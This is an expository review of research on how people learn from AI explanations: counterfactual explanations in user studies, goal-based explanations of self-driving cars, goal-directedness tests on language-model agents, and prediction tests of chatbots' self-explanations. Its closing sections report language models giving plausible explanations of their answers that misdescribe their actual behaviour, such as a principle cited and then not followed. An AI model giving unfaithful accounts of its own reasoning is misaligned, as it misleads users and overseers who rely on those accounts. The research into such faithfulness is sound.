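Byrne's laboratory at Trinity College Dublin ran four experiments that matched the two kinds of explanation more closely. Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decisions and rated how helpful each explanation was. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read causal explanations, such as that she was under the limit because she drank little. Participants then judged 16 new cases on their own.

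The researchers also relabelled the same cases as chemicals, so that the numbers stood for features such as pH and exposure time. An app judged whether each chemical was safe to handle, and participants had little relevant knowledge to draw on. In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less put people over the limit.

| People | Task | The app's decisions | Agreement with the app, drinking | Agreement with the app, chemicals |
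|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Predict the app | Correct | 66% | 56% |
| 173 | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | Correct | 63% | 57% |
| 184 | Predict the app | Reversed | 42% | 52% |
| 186 | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | Reversed | 43% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's output equally well after either. In the second, people imagined that each new case described themselves and said whether they would drive. Those who had read counterfactuals made decisions that agreed with the app slightly more often.

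That advantage depended on the outcome. When driving was safe, readers given counterfactual explanations did better by about 15 percentage points, but when it was unsafe, those given causal explanations did better by about 8. The researchers suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the danger. Counterfactual explanations do this when the outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if..."), and causal ones do it when the outcome was bad.

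The higher scores may also reflect a greater willingness to drive. People who read counterfactual explanations were more willing to drive both when it was safe and when it was not. Because participants had generally been too cautious, this would raise their scores even if their judgement had improved only a little. Outside a laboratory, the 8-point increase when driving was unsafe could easily matter more than the 15-point increase when it was safe.

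When the app was wrong, people no longer preferred counterfactuals, and neither kind of explanation gave better results. In the drinking version, participants agreed with the app less often than they would have by guessing. They had seen 16 examples of the app getting things backwards, but they still answered confidently as if it would be right. An app that is always wrong is an extreme case, and all the examples were close to the legal limit, which made the task hard. Still, the result suggests that the 66% in the first experiment depended a good deal on what people already knew about alcohol. With chemicals, where they had to rely on the examples and explanations, they got about nine of 16 cases right, when guessing would have given about eight.

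### Two possibilities in mind

Byrne's dual-possibility theory is an account of why counterfactuals should help. Someone who hears "the bank refused you because your income was 28" at first thinks of one possibility, an income of 28 and a refusal. Someone who hears "with an income of 32, you would have got the loan" thinks of an income of 32 and an approval, and also of what actually happened. Thinking of both gives people more information and lets them compare the two, but takes more mental effort.

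Much of the evidence comes from studies of language. People who hear "if there had been oranges, there would have been pears" often misremember it as a statement that there were no oranges and no pears. They also find it easier to reason backwards, from the absence of pears to the absence of oranges, than after hearing "if there were oranges, there were pears".

Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, tracked people's eyes as they listened to counterfactuals and ordinary "if" sentences. The screen showed a picture of oranges and pears, the same picture crossed out, and two pictures of other fruit. On average, within about half a second of hearing "oranges" in a counterfactual, people looked more at both the plain and the crossed-out pictures of oranges and pears. With an ordinary "if" sentence, they looked more only at the plain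 one.

Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first two experiments, 21 of 41 participants looked mainly at the fruit, just as they did for an ordinary "if" sentence. Another 11 looked mainly at the crossed-out fruit, and only 9 looked at both. Some theorists hold that people simulate only the imagined situation, and the first group behaved as that view predicts. Others may have considered both possibilities without looking at both pictures. In *Imaginative Thought* (2026), Byrne describes a later experiment, with roses and lilies, in which people's gaze moved back and forth between the two.

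The experiments with apps only partly support the theory. It can explain why people find counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but it also suggests that counterfactuals should help people predict the app's behaviour better, and they did not. Byrne's laboratory proposed that the second possibility a counterfactual brings to mind is more useful when people are making their own decisions. The results of the second experiment fit this proposal overall, but the proposal does not explain why causal explanations worked better for bad outcomes, since a counterfactual about a bad outcome also brings two possibilities to mind.

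The app may also have made part of the benefit redundant, because participants could see the facts of each case on the screen and did not need a counterfactual to remind them. Dai (2025), in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that statements about how things could turn out differently in the future were as effective and satisfying as counterfactuals about the past. This would make sense if users benefit mainly from hearing about an alternative. Sometimes there is no useful alternative. Trapp and colleagues found in their smart-home scenes that when the user could not have changed anything, the two kinds of explanation differed only in wording.

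Counterfactuals had a clearer effect on whether people accepted an AI's advice. Byrne describes experiments with a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When an AI recommended the risky one, only a fifth to a quarter of them switched, compared with about half when the advice came from a human expert. When the AI added that the certain option would have led to a worse outcome in past cases, between a third and nearly half switched. The matching causal explanation, that the outcome had been good because of the recommended option, did not seem to have this effect.

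This supports the idea that counterfactuals make people consider alternatives they had neglected. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so switching does not show better understanding. A counterfactual might persuade people just as well when the advice is bad.

### Learning by trial and feedback

People in these experiments studied finished cases, whereas players in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) make their own choices and see the results. They feed a group of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, which allows 16,807 different meals. The group grows after a good meal and shrinks after a bad one. After every second meal, some players see a counterfactual, a different meal that would have worked better.

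Counterfactual explanations helped players a lot. When growth depended on three plants, none of the 19 players without explanations had more than the minimum of two aliens after 12 meals, while the 20 players with counterfactuals improved steadily. In an easier version with two relevant plants and 43 players, those with counterfactuals were ahead from the fifth meal.

Some of this advantage could come from copying, because each counterfactual in this game describes a better meal. Kuhl and colleagues also asked players which plants mattered. In the harder version, players who saw counterfactuals identified more of these plants correctly. In the easier version, they had far more aliens than the other players but were no better at naming the plants. They had learned what to do but were no better able to say why it worked. That may be enough for a refused applicant who only wants the loan, but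 it won't help someone who has to judge whether the bank's rule is fair.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, then used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest meal that would have worked better. The other saw only "plausible" meals, which had to appear in the data used to train the program. The researchers expected the plausible meals to help players more, because they would show what the data looked like. After excluding 26 of 100 people for inattention and similar problems, they found that the groups performed similarly for most of the game, but players who saw the closest meals did significantly better in the last two rounds.

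This is probably because the closest meal differs less from what the player just tried, so it is easier to see which change mattered. A typical meal also means little to someone who knows nothing about aliens. Plausibility might matter more in a familiar setting such as a loan application, where an odd combination of income and debt would make the applicant doubt the explanation.

The two groups rated the explanations almost equally helpful, at 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5. Those who saw the closest meals were also no better at naming the plants that mattered, so their advantage appeared only in their behaviour.

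People do not always prefer the closest counterfactual either. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 online workers choosing among counterfactuals picked the closest one only about 64% of the time. After a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications, the researchers built a model of how users choose that predicted their preferences 84% of the time. Such a model could help a bank offer applicants advice they are willing to follow, but it would not necessarily select the explanations that teach them most about the bank.

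### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual can also give a range of values instead of a single point. The bank could tell the applicant who earns 28 and owes 4 that it would approve any income from 32 to 36 with any debt from 0 to 4. Even the worst combination, an income of 32 and a debt of 4, scores 60, which is enough for approval.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested ranges on 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI. One group got no explanation, one saw scores for how much each feature had contributed, one got ordinary counterfactuals, and one got ranges. Everyone went through three stages:

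1. *Estimate with help.* Participants saw a house, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price of 20 houses.
2. *Predict the AI.* For 20 more houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the answers and any explanation.
3. *Choose who decides.* For 30 houses, they either let the AI estimate the price or did it themselves.

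In the first stage, people who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than the control group, but people who saw single-point counterfactuals or feature scores did not. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior for understanding. This conclusion is stronger than the results support, because the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. Single-point counterfactuals reduced errors about three quarters as much as ranges did on the study's scale, and this effect narrowly missed significance.

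It is also doubtful that the first stage measured understanding of the AI. Participants could see the AI's prediction, which was generally more accurate than their own, so they would have done better by staying closer to it. The other stages fit this reading. The second stage did test how well participants could predict the AI, and no group was significantly better than another. In the third, people who had seen ranges let the AI decide more often than the control group did, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Ranges may therefore have made people more willing to rely on the AI without making them better at predicting it.

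### Mistaking the AI's features for causes

Users may also draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of an AI. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000. One group saw only this prediction and the factors behind it. Another group also saw a counterfactual for each of nine factors, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. A control group considered the same factors without hearing about an AI.

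For each factor, participants answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For a penthouse, for example, they judged whether people who have one tend to have higher salaries, and whether they would recommend that Tom rent one in the hope of earning more. These questions correspond to seeing and doing, the two lower rungs of Pearl's ladder.

When people learned that the AI used a factor, they thought that factor was a better predictor of salary. Counterfactuals did not raise that estimate significantly further, but they did make people more likely to recommend acting on the factor. They had this effect for nearly all the factors, including office plants and expensive haircuts. The exceptions were an advanced degree and the sector Tom works in, which people already thought could raise a salary.

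If Tom rented a penthouse, the AI's prediction would change but his salary would not. The difference is less obvious with a loan, because the program's output is the decision, so changing an input changes what the applicant gets. The risk of confusing a change in the prediction with a change in the outcome is greatest when an AI estimates something it does not control, such as a salary or the chance of an illness.

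In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note to some versions. The note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations described only the correlations the AI had found. With the note, people who read counterfactuals were no more likely to recommend acting on the factors than people who saw only the AI's prediction.

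That is encouraging, and such a note is easy to add. But participants saw it on a separate page and again before they answered the questions, so a line of small print at the bottom of a letter might have much less effect. The researchers also measured participants' recommendations to an imaginary friend straight after each explanation, so the experiments cannot show how long the mistaken belief lasts.

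### Feeling that one understands

Many studies of explanations simply ask users whether they understand or are satisfied. Psychologists have known for more than twenty years that people are poor judges of this. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the problem in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
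2. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again along the way.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation, and lower still after the question. They had not realised how little they understood until they had to use what they knew. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

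One explanation is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works. They usually want to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio operates. Similarly, a borrower who knows that the bank's program assesses risk may feel they understand the program. In 2021 Chromik and colleagues found the illusion in people who were trying to understand an AI that predicts whether borrowers will default.

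Satisfaction ratings are therefore weak evidence that users have learned anything from an explanation. In the alien game, two kinds of counterfactual got the same ratings but led to different results. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of an app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. Explanations that contrasted one decision with another made users feel they understood the app better, but did not make them better at predicting it, and users tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

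The illusion probably doesn't account for every such gap. People in the SafeLimit experiment gave their ratings after making 80 predictions and seeing the right answers to the first 40, so they had plenty of chances to notice what they didn't know. Counterfactuals may simply be more pleasant to read than a repetition of the facts.

Ratings are still useful because people ignore explanations they dislike, and someone who designs a letter for applicants needs to know whether they find it clear. Ratings are also easy to collect, and researchers continue to use them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, participants rated 85 counterfactuals on questions such as whether each was satisfying, so the researchers could compare the ratings with standard computed measures of quality. A match would show that a program can predict which explanations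 people like. To learn whether people understand the explanations, the researchers would also have to give them a task.

The same task could help users directly. A tool for trying out changes to an application could ask the applicant to predict the bank's decision before revealing it. An applicant who gets it wrong learns something about the bank, and also that they understood it less well than they thought.

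### Beyond a table of features

Nearly all of these experiments used a small table of features with plain names, and the sessions lasted less than half an hour. Two results suggest that people would learn even less from explanations of more complicated systems. Replacing familiar labels with chemical ones lowered agreement with a correct app by 6 to 10 percentage points, although the calculation was the same. With ten features to consider, explanations of house prices did not make anyone significantly better at predicting the AI.

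Users might do better after using a system for longer. Unlike a paid participant in a study, a doctor who works with the same system for a year sees thousands of cases and has reasons to care about its mistakes. Results from the alien game also suggest that people learn more when they try things out and see the consequences. None of the experiments followed users over months, so nobody knows how much of the poor performance comes from the explanations and how much from the short sessions.

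The exact percentages depend on the task and are unlikely to carry over to other systems. People's tendency to fall back on their own knowledge when the app was wrong is more likely to carry over, because people similarly expected GPT-4o to choose as a human would. An explanation of any AI system has to overcome such expectations wherever the system departs from them.

A loan application has a fixed list of entries to change, but a request to a language-model chatbot can be reworded in endless ways, so somebody has to decide which changes count as a test. The explanations in the drinking experiments correctly described the app that users saw, even when the app was wrong about alcohol. But a chatbot's explanation of its own answer may be false, and a user who learns it perfectly will then make wrong predictions about the chatbot.

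## Explaining behaviour by goals and reasons

The explanations in those experiments named features, such as the units of alcohol someone had drunk. People seldom explain one another's behaviour that way. They say that a colleague left a meeting early because she wanted to catch the 5:15 train and thought the meeting would overrun. People often use such wants and beliefs to explain AI systems that act over many steps, such as self-driving cars.

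### Stances, reasons and causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what something does, which he called stances. For a self-driving car that stops at a crossing, they give these explanations:

- *Physical stance.* Pressure in the brake lines pushed the pads against the discs. This relies only on the laws of physics and the state of the parts.
- *Design stance.* The car has a system that brakes when its cameras detect a pedestrian. This also assumes that the system works as its makers intended.
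- *Intentional stance.* The car wants to reach its destination without hitting anyone, and believes that a pedestrian is about to cross. This assumes that the car does what is reasonable given its goals and beliefs.

The intentional stance makes prediction easiest but requires the most assumptions. A passenger who can't calculate a car's brake pressure can still easily predict that it will stop for a cyclist, by treating it as wanting to avoid hitting people. This prediction assumes that the car's cameras recognise cyclists, and will be wrong if they don't.

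The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain human behaviour differently depending on whether they think it was intentional. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze, by its cause, such as dust. They explain an intentional action by reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that led the person to choose it. "She opened the window because the room was stuffy" gives her reason only if she noticed the stuffiness. People also sometimes explain where someone's reasons came from, for example by saying that she grew up in the country, even though she need not have thought about her upbringing when she opened the window.

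The same distinction applies to a self-driving car that slows down beside a parked van. We can give the background by saying that its makers trained it on cautious drivers, or give a reason by saying that a child might have been behind the van. The second explanation is true only if the car's software took that possibility into account.

### Working backwards from an action to a goal

Observers cannot see an agent's goals, so they have to infer them. Psychologists model this inference as inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and looks for an efficient way to reach it. An observer assumes the agent planned this way and works out which goal would make the action sensible.

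Suppose a driverless taxi comes to a fork, and an observer thinks it is equally likely to be going to the airport or the stadium. The airport is 4 minutes away by the left road and 8 by the right. The stadium is 8 minutes away by the left road and 6 by the right. The observer assumes that the taxi usually takes the quicker road:

P(road | destination) ∝ exp(−β × minutes)

The number β sets how reliably the taxi chooses well. If β is 0.5, the taxi turns left 88% of the time when it is going to the airport and 27% of the time when it is going to the stadium. If it turns left, then:

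P(airport | left) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77

An action is evidence of a goal only when the agent could have done something else. If the road to the right were closed, a taxi would turn left whatever its destination, so an observer would learn nothing from the turn about where it was going.

### Helping and hindering

Someone can intend to help without helping, like a small child who slows down the grocery shopping. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg tested whether people consider both the intention and its effect when they judge responsibility. In their animations, a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue agent tries to help or hinder it, and only the blue agent can move the boxes that may block the way.

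In the first experiment, four groups of 50 people watched 30 clips. One group judged what blue intended, another whether red would have succeeded without blue, a third how hard blue had tried, and the fourth how responsible blue was for the outcome.

Gerstenberg describes two clips in which a red agent tries to reach a star and a blue agent pulls a box out of its way. The agents make exactly the same moves in both, but in one, a gap in the wall would have let red through anyway, and people held blue much less responsible for red's success. In a third clip, red could not have reached the star even without blue, but people still held blue responsible for the failure because it had tried to hinder red.

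The best formula for the responsibility ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, was:

responsibility = 2.7 + 0.69 × intended + 0.25 × difference

Here "intended" is how sure people were that blue meant the outcome to happen, and "difference" is how sure they were that the outcome would have been different without blue. The formula's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the counterfactual alone. Replacing intention with effort in the formula lowered the correlation to 0.74, since an agent can work hard either to help or to hinder.

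In the second experiment, with 150 people, the agents also reasoned about each other, so blue could pretend to help. In one clip it picks up a box as if to clear the path, then leaves it there, and red has to turn back and runs out of time. Here the counterfactual had more weight (0.55) than the intention (0.38). The two formulas give quite different ratings for the same judgments:

| Judgments about blue | First experiment | Second experiment |
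|---|---|---|
| Intended the outcome (90), made little difference (10) | 67 | 45 |
| Did not intend it (10), made a big difference (90) | 32 | 59 |

The combined formula again fitted the averages best, but it best described only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. Most of the others fitted a formula with only the intention or only the counterfactual.

In the third experiment, 100 people rated red's responsibility too. Red failed in the second of two rounds, either by ignoring help that had worked in the first round or by running into the same obstruction again. People who had seen both rounds gave red an average rating of 73, compared with 44 from people who had seen only the second. Wu and colleagues could predict much of this by simulating what would have happened if red had learned from the first round. People might also blame a user who keeps relying on an AI system after it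 has failed.

In these experiments, the researchers programmed blue to gain or lose when red did well, so blue's intention was known. Nobody programs a goal into a language model this way, so an observer who infers one has nothing comparable to check the inference against.

### How people explain a self-driving car

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied explanations of 14 animated traffic scenes. They told 54 people where a blue car was going and asked them to explain what it did. Each person saw seven scenes and answered four questions about each. In one scene, the car turns right and stops at a crossing. Typical answers were:

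| What the question asked for | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| A description of the car's actions | It turned right and waited for the pedestrians to cross |
| Why it chose these actions to reach its goal | It wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe |
| How the scene influenced it | The pedestrians and the sharp turn made it slow down |
| Changes that would make it act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once |

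Another 382 people rated 986 of these answers, excluding the descriptions. They judged how much each answer referred to the car's goals, to other road users, and to the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each answer was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a measure of quality.

People often mentioned purposes without being asked to. Of the 361 descriptions, 38% contained phrases that suggest a purpose, though the list of phrases was broad and included "have to". Of the rated answers, 73% combined at least two kinds of explanation.

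Answers about the car's goals and about influences both got slightly higher quality ratings than the counterfactual ones. The best predictor of quality was how far the raters thought an answer referred to the car's goals. Gyevnar and colleagues tested this by removing one predictor at a time and scoring how well the rest fitted the quality ratings, with lower scores meaning a better fit. The fit was worst without the goal ratings, at 14,262, compared with 14,139 without the ratings for road layout and laws and 14,108 without those for other road users. Goals were also the best predictor of whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car.

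In the experiments with the drink-driving app, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a car as an agent and so want to know its reasons, which the usual kind of counterfactual leaves out. "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" identifies what triggered the stop. A counterfactual has to change the action instead to convey the reason, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them".

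Some features of the study may have favoured answers that referred to goals. The raters did not know the car's destination, so an answer that mentioned it gave them new information. The counterfactual question asked for changes to the scene, and people may not have written their answers as explanations. The same people rated both an answer's references to goals and its quality, so a general liking for the answer could have raised both ratings.

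Half of the people who wrote explanations had read that the car was self-driving, and the other half had read only about "a car". The two groups' explanations were equally purposeful and were rated equally good. This suggests that people explain self-driving cars much as they explain other cars. It does not show that people want the same explanations for both, because the raters were always asked about a self-driving car.

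These results fit Maartje de Graaf and Malle's proposal that autonomous systems should explain their behaviour by giving reasons. Miller reports their argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the kind of explanation they give for human behaviour. Some programs store explicit goals and beliefs, from which software can assemble a true explanation. A neural network has no part labelled "goal", and an explanation by goals is not true of it just because users expect one. Gyevnar and colleagues do not claim that goal explanations help people predict what a car will do, since they collected only people's opinions of the explanations.

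### The blocked-route test

A driver who intends to get home will get there by another road if the usual one is closed. In 1890 the philosopher and psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card is in the way, the filings just press against it, whereas Romeo finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet. Gerstenberg likewise says that part of intending an outcome is that one would have adapted one's actions to bring it about if things had gone differently.

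A goal explanation therefore implies something about cases that did not happen, which an experimenter can check. Suppose a robot fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a charger. One explanation is that it fetched the key in order to get through the door. Another is that it has a habit of picking up keys. They make different predictions:

| Change | If it wanted to get through the door | If it has a habit of picking up keys |
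|---|---|---|
| Block the usual path to the key | It takes another path | It may get stuck |
| Leave the door open | It ignores the key | It still picks up the key |
| Replace the key with a door button | It presses the button | It doesn't press the button |

This lets an experimenter test whether a goal explanation is faithful without deciding whether a machine can really want anything. The explanation that the loan system refused an applicant to avoid losses fails this test. The experimenter could add a guarantor who will repay the whole loan if the applicant doesn't. Refusing would then no longer avoid a loss, but the formula would still refuse because it has no input for a guarantor. Avoiding losses explains why the bank chose the formula, but not how the formula responds to new circumstances.

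A system may have a goal and still fail the test because it can't find another route. It can also pass without having the goal, if a different goal would lead to the same actions. The deceptive blue agent looked helpful until helping and hindering required different moves. A tester therefore has to find situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions.

### Checks on language-model agents

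*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports several checks of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model saw a maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. When the researchers rotated or mirrored the maze, or swapped the start and the goal, the model's performance did not change significantly. This is some evidence that it was pursuing the goal rather than following a habit tied to a particular layout.

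They then put a locked door across the route, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. "It fetched the key to open the door" seems a natural explanation, but the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs when they removed the door. Of the moves that did not bring it closer to the goal by the shortest route, 75% were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs.

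Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The door explanation is therefore mostly right, but someone relying on it would not expect the detours. The runs with a door could not have revealed the problem, because the door and the attraction to keys both led the model to the same square.

The researchers also looked for the model's beliefs. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal values, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. A reason explanation such as "it went left because it thought the goal was there" might therefore account for many of the errors.

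This evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open maze, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move can easily match the reconstruction by chance. The figure was 88% in fairly open mazes but only 37% in the densest ones. The researchers could alter the model's moves only by changing its internal values in every layer at once. They leave open whether these apparent beliefs cause the model's behaviour.

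To separate goals from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best its abilities allow − random)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. The researchers first tested how accurately it could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. If random choices average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's real towers 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

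Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower anyway. Developers may have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, so the explanation "it measured the blocks to build the tallest tower" may leave out a competing goal.

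Everitt and colleagues also tested how models respond to setbacks. In one task, a half-built tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild broadly matched the models' other scores, except for the Gemini models. But a program stuck in a loop would also try again, so this is a weaker test than one in which the old method no longer works. In another task, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one, and the model had to correct the effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made nearly full use of their abilities on this task.

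The scores come from models that are now old, and both studies used small artificial worlds. Their methods should also work on newer agents, but the possible goals of an agent that writes software or answers email are harder to list than those of one that looks for a square in a maze.

### Whether goal language informs or misleads

The best argument for goal language is that one short statement can help people predict behaviour in many situations. A passenger who knows that a taxi is going to the airport can predict what it will do at a closed road, in a traffic jam or after a wrong turn. A list of its past turns, or of the inputs that triggered them, would not help much in a new street. Goals also suit listeners who can't imagine the inside of a neural network but have spent their lives imagining what someone with a goal would do.

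Critics can reply that our practice in explaining behaviour by goals comes from dealing with people. "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may lead a listener to assume that the car cares about people in general and would notice a child behind a van. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that such language encourages people to think of the machine as human, with effects that are hard to predict. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility that language models are not best understood as agents. If so, a goal that fits a model's behaviour in one conversation may not fit its behaviour in the next.

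Goal language can also shift responsibility. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a company could describe an accident as though the car had decided what to do, which draws attention away from the people who designed it. The experiments with the red and blue agents suggest that such a description could have this effect, since people held blue more responsible when they thought it had intended the outcome. But participants did not have to divide responsibility between a machine and its maker.

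People can talk about a machine's goals without believing that it has a mind, as they usually do when they say "my laptop won't talk to the printer." The more practical danger is that a listener will expect the system to pursue the goal in situations where it doesn't. An explanation can reduce that danger by including what the system detected and where its behaviour changes: "The car stopped because it detected a pedestrian. It also stops for cyclists, but it can't detect anyone behind a parked van." A passenger can use this to predict what the car will do, and a tester can check it with a bicycle and a van.

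## Testing language models' explanations of themselves

Passengers have to guess why a self-driving car stopped, but anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer. GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered no.

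The example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023). The explanation was sensible and its facts were true, so a reader could not have detected the mistake from the text alone, and it was found only because someone asked the second question.

### The prediction test

The prediction test turns this into a measurement. For language models, it usually goes like this:

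1. *Get an answer and an explanation.* The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. *Alter the question.* The pork belly question is one alteration of the BLT question.
3. *Predict without the explanation.* A person or another language model sees the original question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered one.
4. *Predict with the explanation.* The predictor tries again after reading it.
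5. *Check.* The model answers the altered question in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer.

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The comparison of people's predictions with and without explanations comes from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested students' predictions of simple classifiers. Chen and colleagues applied the test to explanations that language models write themselves, but measured accuracy only with the explanations. On yes/no questions that require several facts, readers' inferences matched GPT-4's answers 81% to 84% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, but some readers might have done well without any explanation.

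Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was. Among explanations for the same question, the more plausible ones did not lead to more accurate predictions (the correlation was about 0.01). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make it more predictable.

### How much the explanations help

Five extra points of accuracy mean more to a predictor who was already right 90% of the time than to one who was right half the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

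normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors (0.06/0.20). Causal power adjusts ΔP in the same way, dividing it by the largest change possible.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The second case in each pair was another patient from the same data who differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer for this second patient. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, correcting between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors.

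In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The explanations were least useful for such moral dilemmas, where they fixed 6% of errors, and most useful for diagnosing diabetes, where they fixed 43%.

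Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Gemma 3 27B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have fixed 91% of the errors. The explanations fixed 35%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

An explanation can be useful without drawing on anything the model knows about itself. To test whether the models' explanations drew on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation that a different model had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations fixed between 30% and 36% of errors, depending on the model family, and the replacements fixed between 28% and 33%. This small but consistent difference is some evidence of self-knowledge, but roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from information another model could also have provided, such as which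 symptoms usually point to heart disease.

### Which questions, and who predicts

An altered question can be too different from the original to test the explanation. Suppose a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. Chen and colleagues point out that a reader still can't predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what weight the model uses for a dollar bill.

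Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of altering yes/no questions. Language models wrote three of the sets, and the other four followed rules from linguistics. The researchers collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. In the part with human participants, 28 students predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them:

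| Change to the question | Example of an altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts added | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? (originally "a car") | 76% | 80% |
| Strength changed | Do some birds fly? (originally "all birds") | 82% | 84% |
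| Assumption reversed | If the sea were 4,000 metres higher, would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of it? | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. With 100 questions of each kind, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. Some of the overall gain in accuracy could come from practice, since everyone first made predictions without the explanations.

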